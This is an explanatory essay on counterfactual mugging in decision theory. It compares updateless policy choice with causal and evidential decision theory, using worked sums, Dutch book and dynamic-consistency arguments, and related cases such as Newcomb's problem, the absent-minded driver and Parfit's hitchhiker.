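# Deciding as if an observed outcome were still unknown: counterfactual mugging and the choice of policies

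## A payment asked for after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will bring. An agent learns how a coin has landed and is then asked for money. Paying gains the agent nothing by then, yet before the toss it would have wanted to be someone who pays, because a reward depended on it. Writers use the case to test whether an agent should judge each act using everything it has learned or carry out the plan that looked best before it learned anything.

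The problem comes from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. A predictor, usually called Omega, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up heads, so the predictor asks the agent for $100. The agent's answer will affect nothing else in the world. The predictor adds that on tails it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. (In Nesov's version, heads and tails are reversed.) Should the agent pay?

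### What the set-up rules out

Many first reactions to the problem are attempts to escape it, and most of the stipulations serve to close an exit.

The predictor is honest, and the agent knows this. When one reader of Nesov's post jokingly demanded $100 in Omega's name, another replied, "I don't believe you." That would be a sensible reply to a stranger, but it doesn't apply to the problem, in which the agent knows that the toss happened and the $10,000 was on offer. This assumption is easier to accept when the sums are modest. When readers changed the demand from $100 to fifteen murders, one objection was that an agent who seems to face such an offer has more probably gone insane than met Omega.

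Omega's honesty does not determine whether the agent will pay, although one early reader thought the agent had to pay because Omega is infallible. After heads, Omega asks for payment without announcing a prediction. If the agent refuses, nothing Omega said turns out false. The refusal only implies that this agent would have received nothing after tails.

The predictor can also work out how the agent would respond to the request even when it never makes the request. It needs this ability in the tails branch. (A branch is one way the toss could turn out, with everything that follows from it. Using the word doesn't imply that the other branches exist.) On tails the agent makes no choice, and the forecast determines whether it receives the money. The agent therefore makes its only decision in the heads branch and can be rewarded only in the tails branch.

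In Nesov's problem, the agent learns about the game and the result of the toss at the same time, when it is too late to sign a contract. An agent who knew of the game beforehand could have signed one with a third party, agreeing to lose $1,000 if it ever refused Omega the $100. When Omega asked for the money, paying would then cost $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so the decision to pay would not be puzzling. Without a contract, whether the agent pays depends only on how it reasons.

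The game is also played only once. An agent who expected a long run of such tosses could count on averaging $4,950 a round by paying whenever asked, and each payment would look like an ordinary business cost. With a single toss, there is no later round in which to recover the money. A reader gave Nesov an everyday example that shows how much this matters. A sweepstakes company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. Two tickets remain, one of them the winner, and you are out when the sellers call. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, picks the loser, and wants his $100 back. Two people who replied thought you should pay him, and one noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob and may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld a winning ticket from a neighbour who was unwilling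 to pay for a losing one. With Omega, you have no such relationship to protect, and the prize explicitly depends on your willingness to pay.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world, so if the coin were truly random, the agent could console itself that another version of it might have received $10,000. Nesov rules this out with a last stipulation, that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of these worlds.

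### The sums

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. This agent has a choice only when it is asked to pay after heads, so it has two policies to compare, paying and refusing. The dollar amounts below are taken as a direct measure of what the agent wants.

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
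| Pay on request | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top right-hand figure is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. This is the value ex ante, from the agent's position before the observation. Ex post, from its position after the observation, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

If *p* is the probability of heads, the policy of paying is worth 10,000(1 − *p*) − 100*p* dollars, or 10,000 − 10,100*p*. This expression gives both values of paying, $4,950 at *p* = 0.5 and −$100 at *p* = 1. Paying is a bad policy in advance only if *p* is above about 0.99. People who disagree about the problem accept this arithmetic but differ over which value of *p* should guide the agent once the request has come.

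The predictor does not have to be perfect for paying to have the higher expected value before the toss. Suppose it predicts both payers and refusers with accuracy *q*. On tails, a payer then collects $10,000 with probability *q*, and a refuser collects it with probability 1 − *q*. The expected advantage of paying over refusing is therefore 0.5 × 10,000 × (2*q* − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive when *q* exceeds 0.505, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

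*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) raises the stakes, so that a policy of paying loses $1,000 on heads and gains $1,000,000 on tails. The ex ante value of paying is then 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and the ex post value after heads is −$1,000. The prize is a thousand times the payment, compared with a hundred times in Nesov's version, so refusal looks more wasteful before the toss. The larger prize gives no further reason to pay to an agent who already knows that the coin came up heads.

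### Why the two standard theories recommend refusal

Most decision theory starts from expected utility. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state of the world that would produce it. The agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

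What the agent has learned affects its decision through the probabilities it uses. Its prior is the set of probabilities it holds before an observation. Its posterior is the set it holds after conditioning on that observation, which means replacing the probability of each hypothesis with its probability given what the agent has observed. In counterfactual mugging, the prior probability of heads is 0.5 and the posterior probability is 1.

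Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The probability of an outcome may depend on the action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT as distinctive in taking that dependence to be causal "rather than merely evidential". Once the coin has landed heads, paying makes the agent $100 poorer and has no other effect of value. It cannot change how the coin landed or what was forecast. An agent who follows CDT therefore compares −$100 with $0 and keeps its money.

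Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rival view that an agent should choose the action that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. One might expect it to favour paying, since an agent's own payment is excellent evidence about what the predictor would have forecast. The calculation goes the other way, however. The agent has to evaluate paying given that the coin landed heads:

expected value of paying, given heads = 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100.

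An agent that follows EDT also refuses to pay. Paying is evidence that tails would have brought $10,000, but the agent knows that the coin did not land tails, so it now gives that outcome probability zero. It therefore expects a loss from paying and $0 from refusing.

CDT and EDT agree here, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem, their best-known dispute, which also involves a predictor. An agent there may take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box holding a sure $1,000. EDT favours taking only the closed box, and CDT favours taking both. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), followers of both theories take both boxes once they can see what the predictor has put in the closed one. The paper also suggests that decision theories might be thought of as ways of calculating the expected utility of following a decision rule, some of which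 condition on the current observation while others do not. CDT and EDT in their usual forms do, so their followers are updateful, meaning that they rank actions by posterior expected utility. An updateless agent ranks policies by prior expected utility and then carries out the best one. This idea is behind updateless decision theory, which grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

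*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents who are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes action counterfactuals from observation counterfactuals. Action counterfactuals concern what would follow if the agent acted differently, and observation counterfactuals concern what the world would be like if the agent had observed different facts. CDT and EDT disagree about action counterfactuals, but counterfactual mugging depends on an observation counterfactual. An agent that has already conditioned on heads gives no weight to the possibility of tails, whether it follows CDT or EDT.

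### Origin, and the missing algorithm

Nesov posted the problem in March 2009. He calculated the expected value as it stood before the coin toss and concluded that one "ought to give up" the $100, but he granted that this looks absurd after the coin has landed. He ended by asking whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". Readers immediately disagreed: one said that he would "of course" hand over the money, while another saw no reason to.

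Drescher (2006) had already discussed a related case with a transparent box in *Good and Real*, a book on choice in a deterministic universe. Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, may also have devised an earlier version, though the evidence is second-hand, from a LessWrong comment that quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran describing it in 2007. In this version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar, had they met one instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions so as to maximize expected utility now, and then to stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. Nesov's problem has the same structure, but it stipulates that the game happens only once, while the traveller's meetings recur daily.

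In July 2009 Yudkowsky included the problem in a list of puzzles for which he had no general theory. He first credited it to Drescher's book, then corrected the credit to Nesov. He said his own decision theory, still largely unpublished, dealt with Newcomb's problem and some similar cases. He was also sure that paying was the right answer to the coin problem. He wrote that it is the only reflectively consistent choice, meaning the only one that leaves an agent with no wish to replace its way of deciding after examining it. He argued that an agent who expects to meet many problems like this one will rebuild itself into an agent that pays. That argument applies less well to Nesov's case, in which the agent meets Omega once and had no notice of the game.

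By the time the predictor asks for payment, the agent knows that the coin came up heads and that the million is out of reach. Yudkowsky wanted to decide "as if" he did not know how the coin had landed, and then to act on that decision although he did know. He could argue informally for this result, but he acknowledged that he could not "exhibit a general algorithm" that produced it. Such an algorithm would have to make an agent's decision in one state of knowledge depend on what it would decide in another, and it would have to use the probabilities that events had before the agent learned their outcomes. The phrase "as if" does not define either operation or specify how much the agent should pretend not to know. In this example, the agent should obviously set aside the result of the toss and keep its belief that Omega is honest, but this is obvious only because of how the story is told.

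The problem therefore raises three questions. The first is what conflicts with what, since $4,950 and −$100 are both correct and an agent could accept both without contradicting itself. The second is whether the agent should pay, and whether any argument for paying still has force for an agent who knows that the coin came up heads and will never play again. If the agent should pay, the third is how a general rule should specify which observations to set aside, which probabilities to use instead, and how the resulting choice determines what the agent does now.

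## Why the verdict conflicts with conditioning on evidence

The dispute is about how much weight an agent should give each outcome of the coin toss when choosing whether to pay the predictor. The agent can pay without doubting that the coin landed heads, and nobody in the dispute thinks it should doubt this. Decision theorists normally take the weights from the agent's current beliefs, so an argument about the weights can be mistaken for one about the beliefs.

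### Belief and weight

LessWrong users distinguished the two, with some confusion, in an exchange a few months after Nesov posed the problem. MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asked where the 0.5s in the calculation for paying come from, and made the question harder by replacing the coin with a marble in an urn. If the marble is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units of utility, and if it is red, Omega gives 1,000 units to an agent that would have paid. The agent has spent years gathering evidence about the colour, and its probability estimate has risen and fallen. Omega then shows it the price history of a prediction market on the same question. MBlume asked which of this information should go into the expected-utility calculation.

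Because the stakes are equal, the value of paying depends heavily on which probability of blue the agent uses. If that probability is *p*, a policy of paying is worth 1,000 − 2,000*p*. Suppose the agent put blue at 40% some years ago and at 70% last week. Paying is worth +200 by the older figure and −400 by the newer one. Once Omega has revealed a blue marble, paying is worth −1,000.

One reader found the answer obvious and recommended "the probability you believe it is now". Another suggested doing the best one can with all the information available. Both are sensible ways to estimate the colour of a marble, but as advice on whether to pay, they assume that the agent should weight the branches by its current beliefs, which is the point in dispute. A third respondent noticed that the calculation that favours paying uses the probability of heads given that someone tossed the coin, and leaves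 out what the agent has learned since. The respondent called this an "utterly alien question about probability estimation".

A later comment in the exchange mentioned a more familiar case, hindsight bias in legal practice. A court deciding whether someone took a reasonable risk asks how likely the accident looked beforehand. The judges know that the accident happened, but they use the earlier probability because they are assessing the decision to take the risk.

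A side bet shows that paying Omega is compatible with complete confidence in heads. Suppose that, right after Omega's request, a stranger offers the agent a bet that costs 50 cents and returns $1 if the coin landed tails. An updateless agent gives each branch its prior weight of 0.5. The stranger makes the offer only after heads, so a policy of accepting loses 50 cents on heads and changes nothing on tails. The policy's prior expected value is −25 cents, so the agent declines. It bets like someone who is certain of heads, and then it pays Omega $100. The agent uses the same weights for both offers, so its different responses must come from how the offers are structured.

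### When conditioning gives the best policy

For most decisions, it makes no difference whether an agent chooses a whole policy in advance or waits for the evidence, conditions on it and then chooses an action.

Let *s* be a full description of how things might be, and *x* the observation that the agent would make in *s*. A policy *f* assigns the action *f*(*x*) to each observation. Let *u*(*s*, *a*) be the payoff if things are as *s* describes and the agent does *a*. The prior expected utility of the policy is then

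value of *f* = sum over all *s* of P(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *f*(*x*)).

Each *s* comes with exactly one observation, so the terms can be grouped by observation. The prior probability P(*s*) equals P(*x*) × P(*s* | *x*), the probability of the observation times the posterior probability of *s*. Substituting this gives

value of *f* = sum over all *x* of P(*x*) × [sum over *s* of P(*s* | *x*) × *u*(*s*, *f*(*x*))].

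The expression in square brackets is the posterior expected utility of doing *f*(*x*) after observing *x*, and it depends on no other part of the policy. The agent can therefore maximize the whole sum by choosing, for each observation, the action that maximizes the bracketed expression. The factor P(*x*) doesn't change which action is best, because it multiplies every option by the same positive number. So an agent that conditions on what it observes and then takes the action with the highest posterior expected utility carries out the policy that was best ex ante.

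It also saves itself a great deal of work, because it never has to plan for observations that it doesn't make.

The derivation depends on two conditions. First, the agent's policy must not change the prior probabilities, which holds for a fair coin. Second, the payoff in each branch must depend only on the action taken in that branch. This second condition, separability, is used in the first line of the derivation, where the payoff in *s* includes *f*(*x*) only for the observation *x* made in *s*.

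### Where the mugging breaks the sum

With two equally likely branches and separable payoffs, the formula reads

value of *f* = 0.5 × *u*(heads, *f*(heads)) + 0.5 × *u*(tails, *f*(tails)).

In counterfactual mugging it reads

value of *f* = 0.5 × *u*(heads, *f*(heads)) + 0.5 × *u*(tails, *f*(heads)).

The last entry has changed. Because the reward on tails depends on the forecast, *f*(heads) appears in both terms and *f*(tails) drops out altogether.

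An updateful agent that has seen heads calculates 1 × *u*(heads, *f*(heads)). Compared with the full sum, this doubles the weight of the first term and discards the second. Doubling the weight is harmless because it scales the utilities of paying and refusing equally. Discarding the second term is also harmless if the agent's choice cannot alter it. The choice can alter that term in the mugging, but not in a gift, where the agent may hand over $100 on heads and the outcome on tails is the same either way.

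| Effect of paying on heads instead of refusing | Change in heads term | Change in tails term | Change in prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | −$50 | $0 | −$50 |
| Counterfactual mugging | −$50 | +$5,000 | +$4,950 |

An updateful agent looks only at the heads column, which is the same in both rows, so it refuses in both cases. Refusing is also the best policy for the gift, but in the mugging the tails amount it ignores is a hundred times as large as the heads amount it considers. Conditioning still gives the correct probability for heads, but maximising one bracket at a time no longer gives the best policy. The agent that pays Omega turned down the stranger's side bet because that bet was separable.

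### An urn in which conditioning comes back

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* has no explicit step in which the agent conditions on evidence. He represents the agent as a program, S, that takes an input and returns an output, and the world as a larger program that runs S. In his model of the coin, the agent starts with $100. On heads, it loses the money if S returns "give $100". On tails, the world program queries the predictor about what S would return on heads, and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". If the predictor is reliable, paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for refusing.

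When S receives an input, it can ignore any world it cares about that never gives it that input and doesn't otherwise depend on its output. It will often behave as if it had set the probabilities of those worlds to zero and rescaled the others, but it doesn't need to do so.

Wei Dai demonstrates this with an example from Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, an urn of five red and five white balls. The balls come out one by one. Before each draw, S sees the colours drawn so far and announces a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, so announcing 0.5 always scores −1, and being certain of the correct colour scores 0. S tries to maximise its average total score over all possible orders of the balls.

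Take the announcement that S makes after one red ball. It affects the score only in runs that open with red. The urn then holds four red balls and five white ones, so if S announces *p*, its average score for the second draw is

(4/9) × log *p* + (5/9) × log(1 − *p*),

which is largest at *p* = 4/9. Conditioning on the first red ball gives the same number. The argument works for every history, because the announcement after one history never affects the score in runs with a different history. The problem is separable, and the policy with the best prior average is to announce the fraction of the remaining balls that are red.

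In Wei Dai's sample run, the first balls are red, red and white, and S announces 0.5, then 0.444, then 0.375. No red balls remain after the seventh draw, so it announces 0 for the last three. The total score is about −7.98. Any other order would give the same total, because there are 252 ways to arrange five red and five white balls, and the probabilities S gives to the colours actually drawn always multiply to 1/252. A program that ignored the draws and always announced 0.5 would score −10.

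The same method handles uncertainty about how someone filled the urn. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's example, the agent gives each of three possible filling processes a probability of 1/3. After seeing six red balls, an updateful agent sets the probability of the urn that began with only five to zero. Wei Dai's program could leave it at 1/3 and still announce the same numbers, because that urn never produces six red balls, so what S would announce after seeing six cannot affect the score for that urn.

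A small change to the rules restores the conflict. Suppose every run that opens with white earns ten extra points, provided S would announce 0.9 after an opening red. Announcing 0.9 instead of 4/9 loses about 0.92 points on average in runs that open with red. Half of all runs do, so the average loss across all runs is about 0.46 points, while the bonus adds an average of 5. The best policy is now to announce 0.9 after an opening red, even though the agent's probability that the next ball is red is still 4/9, so the announcement no longer reports the agent's belief.

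### The price of not knowing

Two well-known arguments defend conditioning. The statistician I. J. Good gave one of them in 1967, when he proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will condition on it. Consider an agent that is about to make an observation before it acts. It can choose a different action for each thing it might see. Without the observation, it would have to choose one action for all cases. The first agent's expected utility is an average of maxima,

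sum over *x* of P(*x*) × max over *a* of EU(*a* | *x*),

while the second agent's is the maximum of an average,

max over *a* of [sum over *x* of P(*x*) × EU(*a* | *x*)].

An agent that observes evidence before acting has an expected payoff at least as high as an uninformed agent's, because it can always take the uninformed agent's action and departs from it only when its posterior favors another. This assumes that improving the action in one case doesn't change the payoffs in the others. Counterfactual mugging violates that assumption, because an agent that keeps the $100 on heads also reduces its payoff on tails from $10,000 to nothing.

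As a result, an updateful agent would pay to remain ignorant. Suppose that, before the toss and the predictor's forecast, the agent can either wait to hear the result before answering any request, or pay to answer without hearing it, by leaving an irrevocable instruction that the predictor takes into account. If it waits, it will refuse after heads, and the predictor will foresee this, so its expected payoff is $0. If it answers in ignorance, it gives both branches a weight of 0.5, instructs the predictor to take the $100 on heads, and expects $4,950. It would therefore pay any amount below $4,950 to avoid learning the result before it answers. The limit is $499,500 with the stakes in Yudkowsky's version, and $3,950 with Nesov's stakes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time under either arrangement.

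The timing of the forecast matters to an agent that follows CDT. If the predictor had already made its forecast, this agent would believe it could not influence whether it received the $10,000. It would refuse to pay even without knowing the result, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant. An agent that follows EDT would still give up money to stay ignorant, because its instruction to pay would be evidence of a favourable forecast.

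An updateless agent never has a reason to pay to avoid learning the result. It would give the same answer with or without that knowledge, so learning the result does no harm. The updateful agent loses $4,950 in expectation because of how it responds to the result, and it can foresee the loss.

### Sure losses over time

The other defence uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. David Lewis constructed a Dutch book against agents that plan to update in some way other than conditioning, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how to construct it, and Easwaran and Stern give a numerical example in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*.

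Suppose an agent is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land on Mars, which it can do only if it launches. Once the rover has launched, the agent should condition on that and become 75% confident in a landing, but the agent will become only 50% confident. A bookmaker who knows this sells the agent three bets before the launch, each at a price the agent considers fair.

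| The agent bets that | Price | Return if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| the rover will land | $30 | $100 |
| the rover will not launch | $45 | $75 |
| the rover will launch | $10 | $25 |

The agent has spent $85. If the rover doesn't launch, the agent gets back $75 and is $10 down. If the rover launches, the agent collects $25. The bookmaker then pays $50 to buy back the bet on a landing, a price the agent now considers fair, and the agent is again $10 down, whether or not the rover lands. In general, the agent loses the gap between the conditional probability and the new probability, times the prior probability of the evidence, times the stake. Here that is 0.25 × 0.4 × $100 = $10.

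The argument has two limits, even without a predictor. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the agent has settled in advance on a particular way of departing from conditioning. The argument also requires that the things the agent might learn exclude one another and cover every case. Gallow showed in 2019 that when they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even an agent that conditions. Neither limit matters for the coin, because the predictor knows the agent's policy and heads and tails don't overlap.

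The Dutch book argument uses bets that pay according to what the rover does, whereas Omega's offer pays according to what the agent would have accepted if the news had been different. An agent that pays Omega still conditions on heads, so a bookmaker cannot exploit it with ordinary bets on the coin. Its dealings with Omega lose $100 on heads but gain $10,000 on tails, so they don't guarantee a loss. The Dutch book supports conditioning as a rule for belief, and the payer follows that rule. Showing that the agent should refuse would require the further premise that it should judge every offer by its posterior expected value, which the rover bets cannot establish because they are separable.

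The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants a similar point, that an agent could sometimes rationally announce a deviant updating rule and leave itself open to a Dutch book, for instance if someone offered a prize for doing so. Omega demands less, because it rewards the agent for acting in a certain way and lets the agent keep accurate beliefs.

Philosophers also dispute whether betting losses over time show any irrationality. David Christensen imagined a husband who thinks rain 25% likely and a wife who thinks it 50% likely. A bookmaker can bet with each of them separately and take $1 from the couple whatever the weather. Christensen thought it obvious that spouses may disagree about the weather, and concluded that a person's earlier and later beliefs need not fit together either. Easwaran and Stern take a middle position, arguing that beliefs should cohere across people, or across one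 person's stages, when these share something they value and can coordinate their actions. Most people's earlier and later stages meet this condition most of the time. Counterfactual mugging is harder to place, because the agent had no notice of the game and so no chance to coordinate beforehand, and because it is unclear whether, after heads, the agent still has any stake in what would have happened on tails. That depends on whether the value that paying had before the toss is a reason to pay after it.

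### What the economists' theorems compare

Economists' theorems about conditioning and planning can seem to show that the payer is making a mistake. The economists who proved them derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. In this tradition, conditioning is the only way of updating that keeps later choices consistent with earlier plans, a result that *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) credits to Ghirardato (2002).

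Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, review a version of the theorem whose short proof shows where separability is used. An agent will receive one of several signals, and a plan assigns an act to each signal. Noor and Yang define dynamic consistency using two plans that differ only in the act for one signal. The agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if, whenever it ranks the first plan at least as high as the second beforehand, it also ranks the first plan's act at least as high once that signal has arrived. They prove that an agent that maximises expected utility both before and after the signal meets this condition if and only if its posteriors follow from Bayes' rule, for some view of its own about how likely each signal is in each state. The proof writes a plan's ex ante utility as a sum over signals, as in the derivation above. The two plans share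 every term except one, so the shared terms cancel, leaving a comparison of the two acts' expected utilities under the posterior.

An agent that seems to update badly may be conditioning correctly on a mistaken view of how signals arise. Noor and Yang are mainly interested in agents that don't fully trust the source of a signal. In one of their examples, an email from a work acquaintance asks for money, and the request is so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam. Someone who refused to pay Omega because they suspected a scam would be a good Bayesian, but the agent in Nesov's problem trusts Omega.

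We can write each plan for the coin toss as a pair, with its result on heads first and its result on tails second. Paying gives (−$100, $10,000) and refusing gives ($0, $0). These plans differ in both places, so Noor and Yang's condition does not apply to them. It applies to plans such as (−$100, $10,000) and ($0, $10,000), which share a result on tails. Everyone prefers the second of these, both before the toss and after heads, but Omega does not offer it.

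Payers and refusers can therefore both have preferences that satisfy the theorem, and both can condition on the evidence. But the refuser is not dynamically consistent in the ordinary sense, because its choice after heads differs from the plan it would have judged best before the toss. In a separable problem, the theorem's sense of dynamic consistency coincides with the ordinary one, because an agent that can choose its action for each signal independently can also produce any combination of the resulting payoffs. The theorem is correct, but it can be used against the payer only if the problem is assumed to be separable, and Omega's offer violates that assumption.

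### Plans that go wrong with no predictor present

Plans and later judgements can also diverge when nobody is predicting anything. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study rules that statisticians choose before they see their data. If a statistician chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff under a prior, that rule stays optimal after the data arrive, as the derivation above implies. Many statisticians prefer not to commit to a prior and use minimax regret instead. A rule's regret in a given state of the world is the difference between its expected payoff and the best that someone who knew the state could achieve. The minimax-regret rule is the one whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

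Lim and Park discuss an example from Stoye (2009) in which a trial compares two treatments. The first succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and the second in 99 of 100. The success rates differ by 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.02, so almost anyone would choose the second treatment after seeing these results. The minimax-regret rule for this kind of trial chooses the treatment whose successes exceed half its number of patients by the larger count. That count is 50 for the first treatment and 49 for the second, so the rule selects the first.

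The payoffs here are separable, since how well a patient does depends on the treatment given, not on what the statistician would have done with different data. But the criterion links the data sets, because it averages a rule's regret within each state over all the data sets that might have turned up, then takes the largest of these averages. Changing the action for one data set can change which state is the worst, so we can't find the best rule by considering each data set separately.

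Any minimax-regret rule in this trial is also the best rule for certain priors, which statisticians call least favourable. Lim and Park prove that every such prior puts all its probability on states in which the two success rates differ by one fixed amount, here about 0.023. Conditioning cannot move probability to a state that started with none, so to accept the rule's choice after seeing the data, a person would have to keep believing that the treatments differ by about two percentage points, even though the observed difference was 44 points.

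The example is extreme, because the design assigns each patient by a fair coin toss and would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. A rule can do badly on such unlikely data with little effect on its average performance. In simulations with 1,000 patients, however, Lim and Park also found that the minimax-regret rule rejected treatments that a standard significance test would have accepted, and did so often enough to matter, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 1. In another of their examples, a rule for combining two studies rejects a policy because the more relevant study came out very slightly negative, ignoring a strongly favourable result from the less relevant one.

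They propose changing the standard used in advance. The statistician first decides how she will judge actions after seeing the data, for example by their worst case within a confidence region. She then ranks rules by averaging those later judgements over the data she expects. This criterion is again a sum with one term for each data set, and she will still want to follow the rule it selects once she has seen the data.

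This brings the earlier judgement into line with the later one, whereas an updateless agent keeps the earlier judgement and acts on it after learning the outcome. But Lim and Park do not always side with the later judgement. Minimax-regret rules are often less cautious than conventional significance tests, and when the two disagree for that reason, Lim and Park fault the test, which the researcher applies after seeing the data.

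## How the problem differs from Newcomb's problem and similar cases

Counterfactual mugging belongs to a family of problems in which an agent's reward depends on what someone expects the agent to do. In several of them, following the best policy seems much more reasonable than it does when Omega asks for $100. Whether these easier cases can be used as arguments about counterfactual mugging depends on two questions.

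Two questions help separate counterfactual mugging from Newcomb's problem and similar cases: whether the agent already knows the outcome when it acts, and whether it gains anything from its policy in the branch it is actually in. To answer the second, we can hold fixed everything that chance decided and ask what the agent would have ended up with under a different policy. After heads, an agent that pays has lost $100 and would have lost nothing by refusing, so it gains nothing from its policy in that branch.

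### When the agent does not know the outcome

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) assumes that she is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory then values taking the closed box alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory treats the contents of the closed box as settled, so it values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, whatever probability the agent gives to the closed box being full.

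The agent has not seen inside the closed box, so it has no observation to set aside, and choosing a policy comes to the same thing as choosing an action. The disagreement is about whether the agent should imagine the forecast changing along with its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares think it should. They compare the agent and an accurate model of it to two working calculators given the same sum, where it makes little sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stays the same. But someone can agree with them about this and still refuse to pay Omega. An agent that follows EDT takes only the closed box and still keeps its $100. (From here on, "policy choice" means the updateless way of deciding, on the assumption that the forecast changes with the policy.)

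An agent can also be ignorant because it has forgotten something. In the absent-minded driver problem, introduced by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver's route has two junctions that look the same. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't remember whether he has already passed a junction, so he has to use the same rule at both. There is no predictor, and LessWrong's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* describes any problem the agent meets as "strictly of its own making".

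If the driver always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, his plan is worth

0 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* finds the maximum by setting the derivative, 4 − 6*p*, to zero. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

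The driver's assessment changes when he reaches a junction and reconsiders his plan. Under this plan he meets the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so three out of every five junctions he meets are first ones. Suppose he therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. The plan is worth 4/3 from the first junction and (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 from the second, so he now values it at (3/5) × (4/3) + (2/5) × 2 = 1.6. If he keeps the 3/5 fixed and looks for the best probability of continuing from now on, he gets 1/3, which appears to be worth 1.8. The plan he judged best at home no longer looks best, although he always knew that he would come to a junction.

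Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny any inconsistency. They hold that a driver at a junction controls only what he does there, and should take his behaviour at the other junction as given. If he continues, he can expect 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second, for an average of (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. If he exits, he gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6. Since neither option is better, he has no reason to abandon the plan. The figure of 1/3 came from letting him change his behaviour at both junctions while keeping his estimate of being at the first junction at 3/5, although a driver who continued with probability 1/3 would be at the first junction three times out of four.

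The value rises from 4/3 to 1.6 because it is averaged over junctions instead of trips, which counts twice each trip that reaches the second junction. The rise therefore isn't good news for the driver either. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues point out more generally that probabilities may change under absent-mindedness even when no new information arrives.

The absent-minded driver lacks the information that would let him do better, while the agent facing Omega has the information and would have to choose as if it didn't. On Aumann and colleagues' analysis, a driver who sticks to his plan doesn't expect, when he acts, to lose anything by it, whereas an agent that pays Omega knows it is losing $100. The driver's case shows that a rational agent's plan can differ from its later judgement about that plan, but it gives an agent that remembers everything no reason to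 act on the earlier plan.

### Known outcomes that the agent owes to its policy

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value her life at $1,000,000. A policy of paying then has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a policy of keeping the money.

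Once she is in the city, the hitchhiker knows the outcome, just as the agent in counterfactual mugging does after heads. Under CDT, she should keep the $1,000, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. She should also keep it under EDT, because given that she is safe, paying is only evidence that she will be $1,000 poorer. Under policy choice, she should pay. Many people share that intuition, and the hitchhiker has benefited from being someone who would pay, while the agent after heads has not. The driver rescued her because he correctly predicted that she would pay, and he would have left her in the desert if she had been someone who would refuse.

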